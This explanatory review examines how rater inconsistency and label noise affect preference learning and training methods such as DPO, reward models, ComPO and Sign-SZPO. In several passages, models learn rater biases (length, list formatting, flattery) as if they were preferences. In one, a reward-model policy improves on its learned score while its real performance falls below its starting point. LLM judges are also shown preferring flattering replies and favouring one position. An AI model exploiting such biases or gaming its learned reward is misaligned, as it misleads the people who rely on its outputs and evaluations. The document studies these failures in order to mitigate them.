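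## Which kinds of rater inconsistency do the noise models leave out?

Most convergence proofs require raters' errors to be independent and favour no direction, and the objective to stay the same. An opinion shared by most raters doesn't fit the symmetric noise that Smirnov and colleagues assume. Real judgements also violate the other assumptions, whether they come from people or from the language models that developers use in their place.

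### Biases that most raters share

Let x be the length of a chatbot's reply in hundreds of words, and suppose the best length is 100 words, so that f(x) = (x − 1)²/2. Raters who are impressed by length might take off half a point of dissatisfaction for every extra hundred words. They then judge by

f(x) − 0.5x,

which is lowest at x = 1.5. The learner ends up with replies of 150 words, however many raters it asks.

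A shared bias can also push raters' accuracy on a pair below one half, which bounded error rules out. Adding votes then makes the majority more likely to be wrong. At 40% accuracy, a majority of 65 votes is right only about 5% of the time, compared with 95% at 60% accuracy.

In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected over 12,000 votes from people comparing answers by AI search tools. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model that included features of the answers, such as length. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so one extra unit of length on their normalised scale raises an even chance of winning to 58%. Citations that supported the claim next to them had a coefficient of 0.285, and irrelevant citations had almost the same, 0.273. These are correlations, and a language model judged which citations were relevant, in a sample of about 800 conversations. Still, voters don't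 seem to have checked many of the sources.

The size of the bias depends on the raters and the task. On a similar platform for questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found a length coefficient of only 0.141, and irrelevant citations counted against an answer.

Preferring long answers isn't necessarily an error, because longer answers may contain more useful information. To separate the effect of features like length from that of content, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had a language model rewrite replies so that mainly one feature changed, such as length, list formatting or jargon. On average, people's preferences were slightly negatively correlated with these features (−0.12). In ordinary preference data, however, annotators chose the reply with list formatting 65.5% of the time when the other had none. Some of the apparent preference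 for such features may therefore be a preference for better content that comes with them.

A good statistical fit can't rule out a shared bias. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if a preference for some format adds a fixed amount to each option's score, the answers still follow a Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the fitted score is the true value plus the bias.

The most direct remedy is to make the options equal in the feature that causes the bias, for example by giving all replies the same length. Another is to estimate the bias and subtract it. *BA-DPO* (2026) does this separately for each annotator, but someone has to name the feature first. In its experiments, correcting for length left a second bias in place. Corrections can also remove preferences that people really have. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work in which two methods of removing length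 bias lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators wanted the longer reply.

### Does the order of the options matter?

Chen and colleagues use a definition in which swapping the two options always reverses the oracle's answer. A customer who tends to prefer whichever cup comes first breaks this rule. If coming first is worth b points, a Bradley–Terry customer picks the first cup with probability F(t + b), where t is that cup's true advantage over the second.

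Serving the cups in random order removes the bias, since two equally good cups then each win half the time. But the customer is still less sensitive to the real difference. If the first of two equal cups wins 73% of the time (b = 1), the café needs about 1.6 times as many answers to compare close pairs as it would if order had no effect. If it records the order and estimates b, it needs about 1.3 times as many.

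The sign update doesn't need this precaution. Even if the café always serves x + γe first, the directions e and −e are equally likely, so a preference for the first cup adds random movement without changing the target. But if the café uses golden-section search and always serves the cup with less sugar first, it will tend to end up with too little sugar.

The order of the options seems to have a fairly small effect on people, at least when they compare chatbot replies. *PARIKSHA* (2024) showed 10% of its pairs again with the options swapped, and people's answers were consistent over 90% of the time on average. Some of the remaining inconsistency comes from ordinary slips, so the effect of order must be even smaller.

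### Errors that come in clusters

Ten raters who make 100 judgements each provide less information than 1,000 separate people would, because one person's errors tend to be alike. If any two errors by the same rater have a correlation of ρ, and each rater makes m judgements, then n judgements carry as much information as

n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. This number is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.05, the 1,000 judgements are worth 1,000/5.95, or about 170. If 100 raters made ten judgements each, they would be worth about 690. Asking the original ten raters to continue helps little, since each of them can never be worth more than 1/ρ = 20 independent judgements.

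Errors can also cluster by question, when many people misread the same one. Kohli (2026) estimated this effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, using three sets of language-reasoning questions with 100 human answers per question. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority's, and found that a panel of ten people was equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The ten answers were drawn at random from each question's pool, so the correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder or more ambiguous than others.

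Raters might also share a temporary state, for example if they are on a team working to the same deadline. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises this possibility and proposes an audit, but doesn't measure the effect.

To reduce clustering by rater, the café can use more raters, ask each fewer questions and assign the questions at random. It should also calculate its margin of error from differences between raters. Treating the 1,000 judgements as independent would make that margin about 2.4 times too small.

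### Standards that change during collection

Raters may change their standards while the learner is still asking questions, in which case there is no fixed f to find. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked phrases they found annoying in research papers. One marked 5.6% of phrases from recent papers in a first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on another day, with a steady rate within each batch. The same annotator also labelled 80 items twice without being told they were repeats. Two labels changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which is too few changes to confirm a shift.

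A pairwise comparison may be immune to this sort of drift, which can cancel out like a shared mood.

Raters' accuracy can also drift. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses data from 2,571 crowd workers who each labelled 200 images. They were right 94.9% of the time on average, but some became considerably more or less accurate during the session. Such changes affect how fast a learner makes progress but not what it eventually learns, unless the people who become careless also have different tastes from the rest.

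The target changes only if people start to want something else. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), annotators compared videos of a robot folding shorts and named their own criteria. As the robot improved, their criteria shifted from overall fold quality to wrinkles and alignment. Their preferences may have stayed the same, though. They could have cared a little about wrinkles from the start but mentioned them only once the folds were good enough for wrinkles to decide the comparison.

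Suppose the café's customers change, so that the best recipe rises steadily from 40 to 46 grams of sugar over 1,000 answers. With normally distributed favourites and the best steps of the form η/k, each new recipe is roughly the average of all the past targets, so the café ends near 43 grams, three grams below the target. With constant steps of 0.1 grams, the recipe would trail the target by only about 0.75 grams, but it would keep fluctuating by about 0.8 grams.

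Whether the café should follow the change depends on its cause. If customers have learned to appreciate good chocolate, their latest answers are the most useful, but if they have stopped paying attention, their earliest answers are more useful. Repeating some early pairs later can reveal that answers have changed. Presenting items in random order stops the drift from favouring whichever items come last.

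### Cycles and context

A rater who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a has no objective f, because f would have to satisfy f(a) < f(b) < f(c) < f(a). One customer can easily produce such a cycle. Suppose she picks the cup that wins on at least two of sweetness, texture and smell, and the cups rank as follows:

| | Sweetness | Texture | Smell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup a | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Cup b | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
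| Cup c | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |

Pairwise judgements can form a systematic cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, when different aspects of the items decide different comparisons. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) gives this type of explanation.

Cycles can also come from noise. A rater who answers all three pairs by coin flip produces a cycle 25% of the time. A rater with a fixed ranking who answers each pair correctly with probability p produces one with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% at p = 0.9. To distinguish noise from cyclic preferences, a researcher can ask about the same three pairs again. At p = 0.9, random errors would produce the same cycle both times in only 0.7% of cases, whereas a rater with cyclic preferences would usually repeat it.

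Measured cycles are rare. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined several people's judgements of search results and found that clear preferences were transitive in 96% of triples. An error rate of about 4% per comparison could explain the exceptions. Transitivity fell to 32% for one kind of chain involving ties, which is not very surprising, because someone who can't taste the difference between 38 and 39 grams, or between 39 and 40, may still be able to tell 38 from 40. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* also describes violations of transitivity as relatively scarce, and recommends that researchers report how often they occur.

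A group can have cyclic preferences even when none of its members do. If one customer ranks three cups abc, another bca and a third cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) simulated populations with random shares of the six possible rankings and found cycles in about 6% of them. A model that adds noise to one shared objective doesn't allow for such cycles, but a model with rater states does, since every customer has an objective and so does the average.

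Answers can be incompatible with a single Bradley–Terry score even without a cycle. Under that model, the log odds of winning must add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. If a beats b 70% of the time and b beats c 70% of the time, a must beat c about 84% of the time. Xing tested this rule on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two anonymous chatbots, and found larger deviations than chance would explain.

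Xing attributes such deviations to limited attention. Some differences matter a lot but are hard to notice, such as a subtle factual error, so raters split almost evenly on pairs that differ in these ways. This can make a fitted model wrong even when most raters are right about every pair. Suppose A is truly better than B, and B is better than C. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, while B beats C 88% of the time because the difference is obvious. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B above A.

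Attention isn't the only possible explanation for the Chatbot Arena result, since a mixture of people with different tastes can break the rule too.

When no single score fits the judgements, adding a disturbance to f doesn't help. The sign update may keep moving in a circle, and a fitted score depends on which pairs the researcher asked about. One remedy is to fit several rankings and estimate how often each applies. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for language models, whose preference cycles can come from switching between orderings that are each consistent.

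Some answers depend so much on context that there may be no preference to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which a person had given identical content different scores. They judged that in 25 cases the content, such as a generic greeting, gave no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 14, the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot, depending on which aspect stood out. Only one case looked like a real preference that had changed. Averaging many answers to such questions gives a precise number that reflects the circumstances in which the questions were asked as much as the people who answered them. It may be better to let raters say they have no preference.

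### Language models as judges

Developers often save money by asking a language model which of two replies is better. The model can make almost exactly the same mistakes each time, so asking again doesn't help. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), an automated judge picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons, but swapping the order of the options changed the winner in 8.5 to 8.8% of pairs. Repeating the questions without swapping the order would therefore have made the judge seem more reliable than it was.

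Order effects are often larger than that. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models judge summaries of 200 news articles. When the judges had to choose a winner, swapping the summaries changed the verdict in 24 to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout. Random guessing would change it in 50%, but the judges mostly favoured the summary placed next to the article. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined 27 sets of choices by various models and found that position decided between 8 and 84% of items, with a median of 40%.

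Position bias is a particular problem for a learner close to its target, because the options being compared are then similar in quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-4's position bias was stronger when the options were close and almost disappeared when one was much better.

Model judges also have stylistic biases. In the study by Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won 74% of the time, but 57% once they limited every summary to about a tenth of its article's length. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that model judges preferred the more flattering version of a reply about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Replacing people with a model can therefore introduce a bias that the people didn't have.

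Using several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Kohli asked nine models from seven developers to answer 1,000 of the language-reasoning questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more models could never raise the equivalent above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a set of pairwise comparisons, the nine were equivalent to two independent votes. Weighting the models by accuracy, or using a standard method that estimates each one's error pattern, recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

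How often cycles occur depends on the judge. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) found them in 21 to 23% of cases with GPT-3.5-Turbo, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. With the stronger GPT-4-Turbo, the rate was 4% when the options clearly differed in quality and 8% when all three were similar. Many cycles seem to result from position bias. When Zarei and colleagues looked only at triples in which every verdict stayed the same after the order was changed, at most 1.7% contained a cycle. For some judges, however, fewer than 165 of the 800 triples met this condition.

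Several inexpensive measures reduce these errors. Judging every pair in both orders exposes position bias, and averaging the two results removes much of it. In the summary experiment, disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65% when the judge was both allowed to declare a tie and prompted to reflect before choosing. Xu and colleagues recommend comparing all options with each other instead of with one fixed baseline, which brought their ranking slightly closer to one based on human votes. But a judge can pass all these tests and still consistently prefer the wrong reply, so developers also need to check a sample of its answers against careful human judgements.

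### Sorting the sources of inconsistency

In the table, an error that averages out disappears at the usual rate as the learner collects more judgements. An error that slows learning makes each judgement less informative, and one that moves the answer remains no matter how many judgements the learner collects.

| Effect | Source of inconsistency | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels | A mood or general strictness that shifts both options equally | Showing both options together |
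| Averages out | Independent slips | More answers |
| Averages out | A preference for first or second place, if the order is random | Recording the order |
| Averages out | Symmetric differences in taste, with some raters nearly undecided | More raters |
| Slows learning | Less reliable answers on close pairs | Comparing options that are further apart, where f allows it |
| Slows learning | Correlated errors by the same rater | More raters with fewer questions each |
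| Slows learning | Accuracy that falls during a session | Repeated pairs and attention checks |
| Moves the answer | A bias that most raters share | Equalising the feature, or estimating the bias |
| Moves the answer | Lopsided tastes, or careful raters who want something different | Close pairs for lopsided tastes; no full correction for unequal care |
| Moves the answer | Criteria that change during collection | Repeating early pairs; constant steps |
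| Moves the answer, or leaves none to find | Cycles and context effects | Several rankings; a "no preference" option |
| Moves the answer | Repeatable errors of a model judge | Both orders, and checks against people |

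## What happens when models are trained on noisy preferences?

A model trained on randomly flipped labels usually learns which option people prefer but underestimates how strongly they prefer it. Errors tied to a feature of the options, such as length, do more damage, because the model learns them as if they were preferences. In most experiments a computer adds the errors at random, so the results provide little evidence about the more damaging kind.

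### Random flips in a reward model

Suppose people prefer one chatbot reply to another 90% of the time, and a fault then swaps 20% of the stored labels at random. In the dataset, the preferred reply wins

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%

of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model turns a win rate p into a score difference of log(p/(1 − p)), which falls from 2.20 to 1.05. For a flip rate ε, the general formula is

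stored win rate = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

If the flip rate ε is below one half, the reply that wins most of the clean comparisons also wins most of the stored ones. But if 20% of the labels are flipped, no reply can win more than 80% of the time, so the score difference for a pair can't exceed 1.39, even if everybody prefers the same reply.

Smaller score differences weaken the effect of training. In the usual setup, training multiplies the odds of producing one reply instead of another by exp(score difference/β), where β controls how closely the model must stay to its starting point. With β = 1, training on the clean labels multiplies the odds by 9, and training on the labels with flips multiplies them by 2.8. A developer can't fully compensate by lowering β, because large differences shrink by a larger factor than small ones.

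This uneven shrinkage can reverse the order of two replies that nobody compared directly. Suppose reply A beats C 99% of the time, B beats D 90% of the time, and D beats C 90% of the time. With no labels flipped, A scores 4.60 points above C and B scores 4.39 points above C, so A ranks first. With 20% of labels flipped, A scores 1.35 points above C and B scores 2.09 points above C. A reward model fitted to these three pairs would then rank B first, however many labels it had for each pair.

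### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the training loss so that random flips cancel out on average. Let z be the score of the stored winner minus the score of the stored loser. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) and reward models both minimise the average of

ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)).

The corrected loss is

[(1 − ε)ℓ(z) − εℓ(−z)]/(1 − 2ε).

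With ε = 0.2, this is 1.33 times the loss for the stored label minus 0.33 times the loss for the opposite label. The stored label is right 80% of the time, so on average the terms for the wrong label cancel and the loss for the right label remains.

Because ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, the formula simplifies to

ℓ(z) − εz/(1 − 2ε).

The correction therefore adds a constant pressure to widen the gap between winner and loser. In ordinary DPO, a pair has little influence once the model strongly agrees with its label. With the correction, every pair continues to influence training, including mislabelled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that updates on flipped pairs go further in the wrong direction, and they rely on correct labels outnumbering flipped ones.

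Their theory assumes that ε is known. If the developer guesses it, the result can be badly off. The table shows the score difference that the corrected loss gives for the pair above, where the true difference is 2.20 and the true flip rate is 20%.

| Assumed flip rate | Fitted score difference |
|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary loss) | 1.05 |
| 10% | 1.39 |
| 20% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 3.89 |
| 26% or more | Grows without limit |

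Even with the correct flip rate, training pushes the score difference between two replies up without limit if one happens to win more than 80% of their stored comparisons. When each pair has only one label, one reply always wins 100% of them. The scores then stay finite only if the pairs share structure within the model, the weights are limited, or training stops early.

A stored win rate of 74% could come from noisy labels and a stronger preference or from clean labels and a weaker one, so it isn't enough to determine the flip rate. Very easy pairs are more informative. In the kidney experiments, people departed from their usual answer on about 1% of the obvious pairs, so a uniform flip rate of 20% or 40% would describe those participants poorly.

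Chowdhury and colleagues also consider predicting the stored labels directly. The model keeps its own win probability p, but the loss compares the labels with 0.2 + 0.6p. Predicting a stored win rate of 74% requires p = 90%, so with enough labels per pair this method also recovers the difference of 2.20. They object that the loss is biased, but that doesn't necessarily bias the answer. The loss also has a smaller and smaller gradient on pairs that the model has already learned.

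Label smoothing is a popular alternative that treats every stored label as only, say, 80% certain. This makes the model's predictions less extreme, which limits overfitting, but it shrinks the scores a second time. In the example, the fitted difference falls from 1.05 to 0.59.

With the correct flip rate, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the error is at most of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

for n labels and a model whose scores are linear in d adjustable weights. For neural networks in general, their bound doesn't shrink to zero. Keeping the linear bound the same takes 2.8 times as many labels at 20% flips and 25 times as many at 40%. These are the same factors as for bounded error, because a random flip is a slip with a fixed probability.

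### Does the correction work in practice?

In their main experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier chose the better review in each pair and also scored the final results, so the right answer was known. They removed pairs with nearly equal scores, randomly flipped 40% of the labels in the remaining 12,000 pairs, and trained on 10,000 of them.

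| Training method | Average sentiment score after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO on flipped labels | 0.88 |
| DPO with label smoothing | 0.83 |
| DPO with the corrected loss | 0.99 |

The correction also helped in training a separate reward model. The final score was 0.94 with the correction, 0.87 with label smoothing and 0.78 with the ordinary loss. These are large effects, but the simulation exactly satisfied the correction's main assumption, that all labels are equally likely to be wrong, and it left out the pairs that people would find hardest.

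A second experiment used Anthropic's helpful-harmless dataset, which contains human choices between chatbot replies. The researchers added no flips, tried assumed flip rates from 10 to 40%, and found that 10% worked best. The score was how often other models rated the trained model's replies above the ones that people had originally chosen. With Llama-2-7B, the improvement over the starting model was 51.2% for the corrected loss, 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for label smoothing. The order was the same with GPT-2 Large, but the differences were smaller.

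This is better evidence about human labels, but it doesn't show that the correction removed human errors. With an assumed error rate of 10%, the correction makes the initial gradient from each pair 25% larger, which might have improved the results even if every label had been right. The 10% rate was also assumed rather than measured. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite estimates that the same dataset contains 25 to 30% noise.

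### Stopping before the model memorises the errors

A large model that trains for long enough can memorise every wrong label, so Im and Li study what a model has learned after a limited number of steps. At the start of training, all examples affect the model about equally, so its updates mostly follow their average. Randomly flipping labels with probability ε < 1/2 multiplies the expected average by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, and the remaining random error becomes small with enough examples.

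In their analysis the model chooses between the same two responses every time, and the prompt determines which is right. The model represents each prompt as a point on a sphere in d dimensions. Prompts with the same right answer cluster around a common direction, and a number γ measures how tightly. If the two directions are far enough apart and training stops early enough, the error rate on new prompts is at most

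c · exp(−dγ²/(5(2 + γ))),

where c is a constant. This holds for any flip rate up to one half minus a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N/N), where N is the number of training examples. With many examples, the model can therefore tolerate a flip rate close to 50%.

The bound's usefulness depends on the clusters. With d = 512 and γ = 1, the exponent is −34, so the guaranteed error is practically zero, but with γ = 1/8 the exponent is only −0.75 and the bound guarantees almost nothing.

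Im and Li also analyse labels that are less reliable when the two responses are closer in quality, as under a smooth link, and obtain nearly the same results as for random flips. But in their model, when d is large, almost all prompts in a cluster are about equally far from its centre, so they can replace the varying error rates with a single one. The results for the two kinds of noise might differ more on a dataset that mixes obvious pairs with very close ones.

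The experiments used Llama models fine-tuned on Anthropic's tests of traits such as "willingness to make acausal trades" and "desire to remove safety precautions". The training methods were DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All the noise was simulated, with the flip rate raised from 0 to 50% in steps of five points and results averaged over ten runs per setting. In Llama-3.1-8B's internal representation, the acausal-trade examples were 18.3 units apart, compared with 5.1 for the safety-precautions examples, and accuracy on them stayed high until much higher flip rates. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions separated the examples better and was more robust to noise, while a smaller model did worse on both.

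A developer could measure this separation before training to judge how much random noise a dataset can tolerate. This measurement wouldn't show whether the labels are right, since a model can also clearly separate long replies from short ones.

### Learning from rankings

Some methods use comparisons to choose each update instead of fitting a loss to stored labels. An early example is ZO-RankSGD, a 2023 method that Tang and colleagues used to adjust images. In each round, it makes m random variations of the current version and gets a ranking of the best k. It converts the ranking into pairwise results (ten for a full ranking of five variations), then averages the differences between winners and losers to find a direction for the update.

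More pairwise results don't always help. In simulations, fully ranking ten variations worked better than picking the best of 100, even though the ranking gives only 45 pairwise results and the pick gives 99. All 99 involve the same winner, so they repeat much of the same information. If a human rater chose the wrong winner, that mistake would also affect all 99.

Tang and colleagues tested the method on two mathematical functions with 100 variables and on three simulated robots. A computer ranked the options by their true values, and the method did about as well as one that saw the values themselves. They report that it remained robust when Gaussian noise disturbed the rankings, but their convergence theorem assumes correct rankings, and they leave a theory of noisy rankings to future work. In the image experiment, the researchers did the ranking themselves, but nobody measured how consistent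 their judgements were.

### What counts as noise in ComPO?

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ComPO*, use "noisy" in a different sense. They call a pair noisy if the language model assigns the two replies probabilities within a factor of about 20 of each other. The label on such a pair may still be correct. For example, if two replies differ only in one number, a person may easily see which is right even though the model assigns both the same probability.

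When two replies are similar, DPO may make both less likely even as it widens the gap between the preferred and the rejected one. The lost probability can shift to a worse reply. For example, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely.

ComPO sets the similar pairs aside, trains on the rest with DPO, and then returns to the similar ones. For each batch of these, it tries about 1,600 to 1,800 small random changes to the model's last layer. An oracle checks whether each change makes the preferred reply more likely and the rejected one less likely. ComPO combines the results into one update, but skips the batch if fewer than about 20% of the changes pass this check.

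The convergence theorem assumes a smooth objective f that falls exactly when the oracle approves a change. No such objective exists if the model can change the two likelihoods independently. Consider three versions of a model, with log-likelihoods measured relative to version P:

| Version | Preferred reply | Rejected reply |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 |
| Q | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| R | +0.01 | −0.01 |

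The oracle approves neither the change from P to Q nor the reverse, so f must be equal at P and Q. For the same reason, f must be equal at Q and R. But the oracle approves the change from P to R, so f must be lower at R than at P, which is a contradiction. The case for ComPO therefore depends on its experiments.

Those experiments used UltraFeedback, a dataset whose labels come from AI feedback, without adding errors to it. The main measure was how often a judge model preferred the trained model's replies to GPT-4 Turbo's, after adjusting for length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this win rate rose from 32.6% with DPO alone to 35.8% with DPO plus ComPO. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it rose from 24.1% to 26.2%, but the win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark, which doesn't adjust for length, fell from 14.4% to 10.5%.

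The ComPO figures in this comparison are the best of five runs. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the five runs averaged 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the typical gain over DPO was about one point instead of two. ComPO also added 0.8 to 2.1 points to models trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO.

In their 2026 extension, Chen and colleagues add an online version. The algorithm generates replies during training only to estimate how far the model has moved from its starting point, and it collects no new preferences. If the model has moved too far, the algorithm takes shorter steps. It also returns to batches on which earlier updates succeeded.

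| Model | DPO | With ComPO | With online ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.3% | 16.2% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 11.7% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 38.3% | 40.0% | 42.6% |

Each length-adjusted win rate in the table is a single reported result. If these models vary between runs as much as Mistral did, the gain for Llama could easily be due to chance. Even if the gain is real, ComPO can't correct a wrong label, because its oracle only returns the stored labels.

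### Voting on which robot policy is better

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, use comparisons to train robots in simulation. A policy is the rule by which the robot chooses its movements. In each round, the method

1. makes a random change to the policy
2. runs the old and the new policy and asks which performed better
3. repeats this N times and takes a majority vote
4. moves the policy in the direction of the change if the new policy won, or in the opposite direction if it lost.

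The vote estimates only the sign of the difference between the policies, so the method doesn't require a known link function, as long as the function is increasing, is symmetric between the two options, and has a positive slope at zero.

Luck makes these comparisons less straightforward than tasting two recipes. Suppose one policy moves the robot 10 metres on every run, and another moves it 9 metres on 90% of runs and 100 metres on the rest. The second averages 18.1 metres, but a careful judge who sees one run of each prefers the first 90% of the time. Collecting more of these votes makes the majority more likely to favour the first policy, even though its average is lower. If the judge instead compares averages over 20 runs of each, the second policy wins unless all 20 of its runs are 9 metres, which happens 12% of the time. But as Zhang and Ying note, people may not be able to average many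 runs accurately.

Their convergence bound has a separate term for this problem, which shrinks when each judgement covers more runs but not when the learner collects more votes. Another term comes from the limited number of votes, N, and shrinks like 1/N^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many votes.

In the experiments, a computer generated the judgements using either a logistic link, as in Bradley–Terry, or a linear one. Zhang and Ying compared Sign-SZPO with several methods, three of which assume a logistic link. One of the three, ZPG, uses that link to convert vote shares into differences in performance. The table shows the average final score, where higher is better.

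| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

When the link changed from logistic to linear, Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points in each task, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's larger loss to its wrong assumption about the link. However, every method received only one comparison per update, so the vote share was always 0 or 100%. A formula that converts this share into a difference can then return only two values, equal in size and opposite in sign. ZPG therefore also works like a sign update here, and its larger loss may come from its step length.

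For the same reason, the experiments didn't test majority voting, but they show that a method can learn from single noisy answers if the noise comes from a fixed link. The reward-model method ended with a worse policy than the one it started from, even though its score under the learned reward kept improving. In the version published in 2026, Zhang and Ying describe the experiments as a proof of concept, not a definitive test with people.

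### Random flips and errors that follow a feature

None of the simulated errors described so far favours a particular feature of the options, such as length. This matters because errors that do can teach a model to prefer that feature. In a set of 1,000 pairs of replies, for example, the longer reply might be better in 700 pairs and the shorter one in the other 300. If a computer flips 30% of the labels at random, about 70% of the labels in each group are still right, and a model with enough data learns to pick the better reply. If raters choose the longer reply every time, 30% of the labels are again wrong, but length predicts every label, so the model learns to prefer longer replies and gets the other 300 pairs wrong.

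The corrected loss can't remove the model's bias toward longer replies. It assumes every label is equally likely to be wrong, so it only makes the bias stronger. Looking for suspicious labels may not help either. A common method flags labels to which the model assigns a low probability, but a model that has learned to favour longer replies wouldn't assign a low probability to any label here.

Im and Li suggest that their guarantee would still apply if every example had its own flip rate, with the average rate in place of ε. They argue that their proof only needs to control the number of wrong labels. The example shows that this can't be true in general, because both datasets contain 30% wrong labels but lead to opposite results. The suggestion works only if the flip rate is unrelated to the features the model learns from.

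A weaker bias can be harder to notice. Suppose the labels are right 90% of the time when the better reply is longer and 60% of the time when it is shorter. A Bradley–Terry model with one score for quality and one for length then gives a reply 1.30 points for being better and 0.90 for being longer. It still picks the better reply in every pair, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the bias. But a language model trained against these scores could gain about 70% as much by writing longer replies as by writing better ones.

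*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines several types of noise that depend on features of the options and adds them to preferences in DMControl and Meta-world, two collections of simulated control tasks. The noise is again simulated, but some labels are more likely to be wrong than others. Existing denoising algorithms had difficulty detecting it. The paper also finds that judgements from vision-language models, which can replace people in comparing a robot's attempts, resemble this noise.
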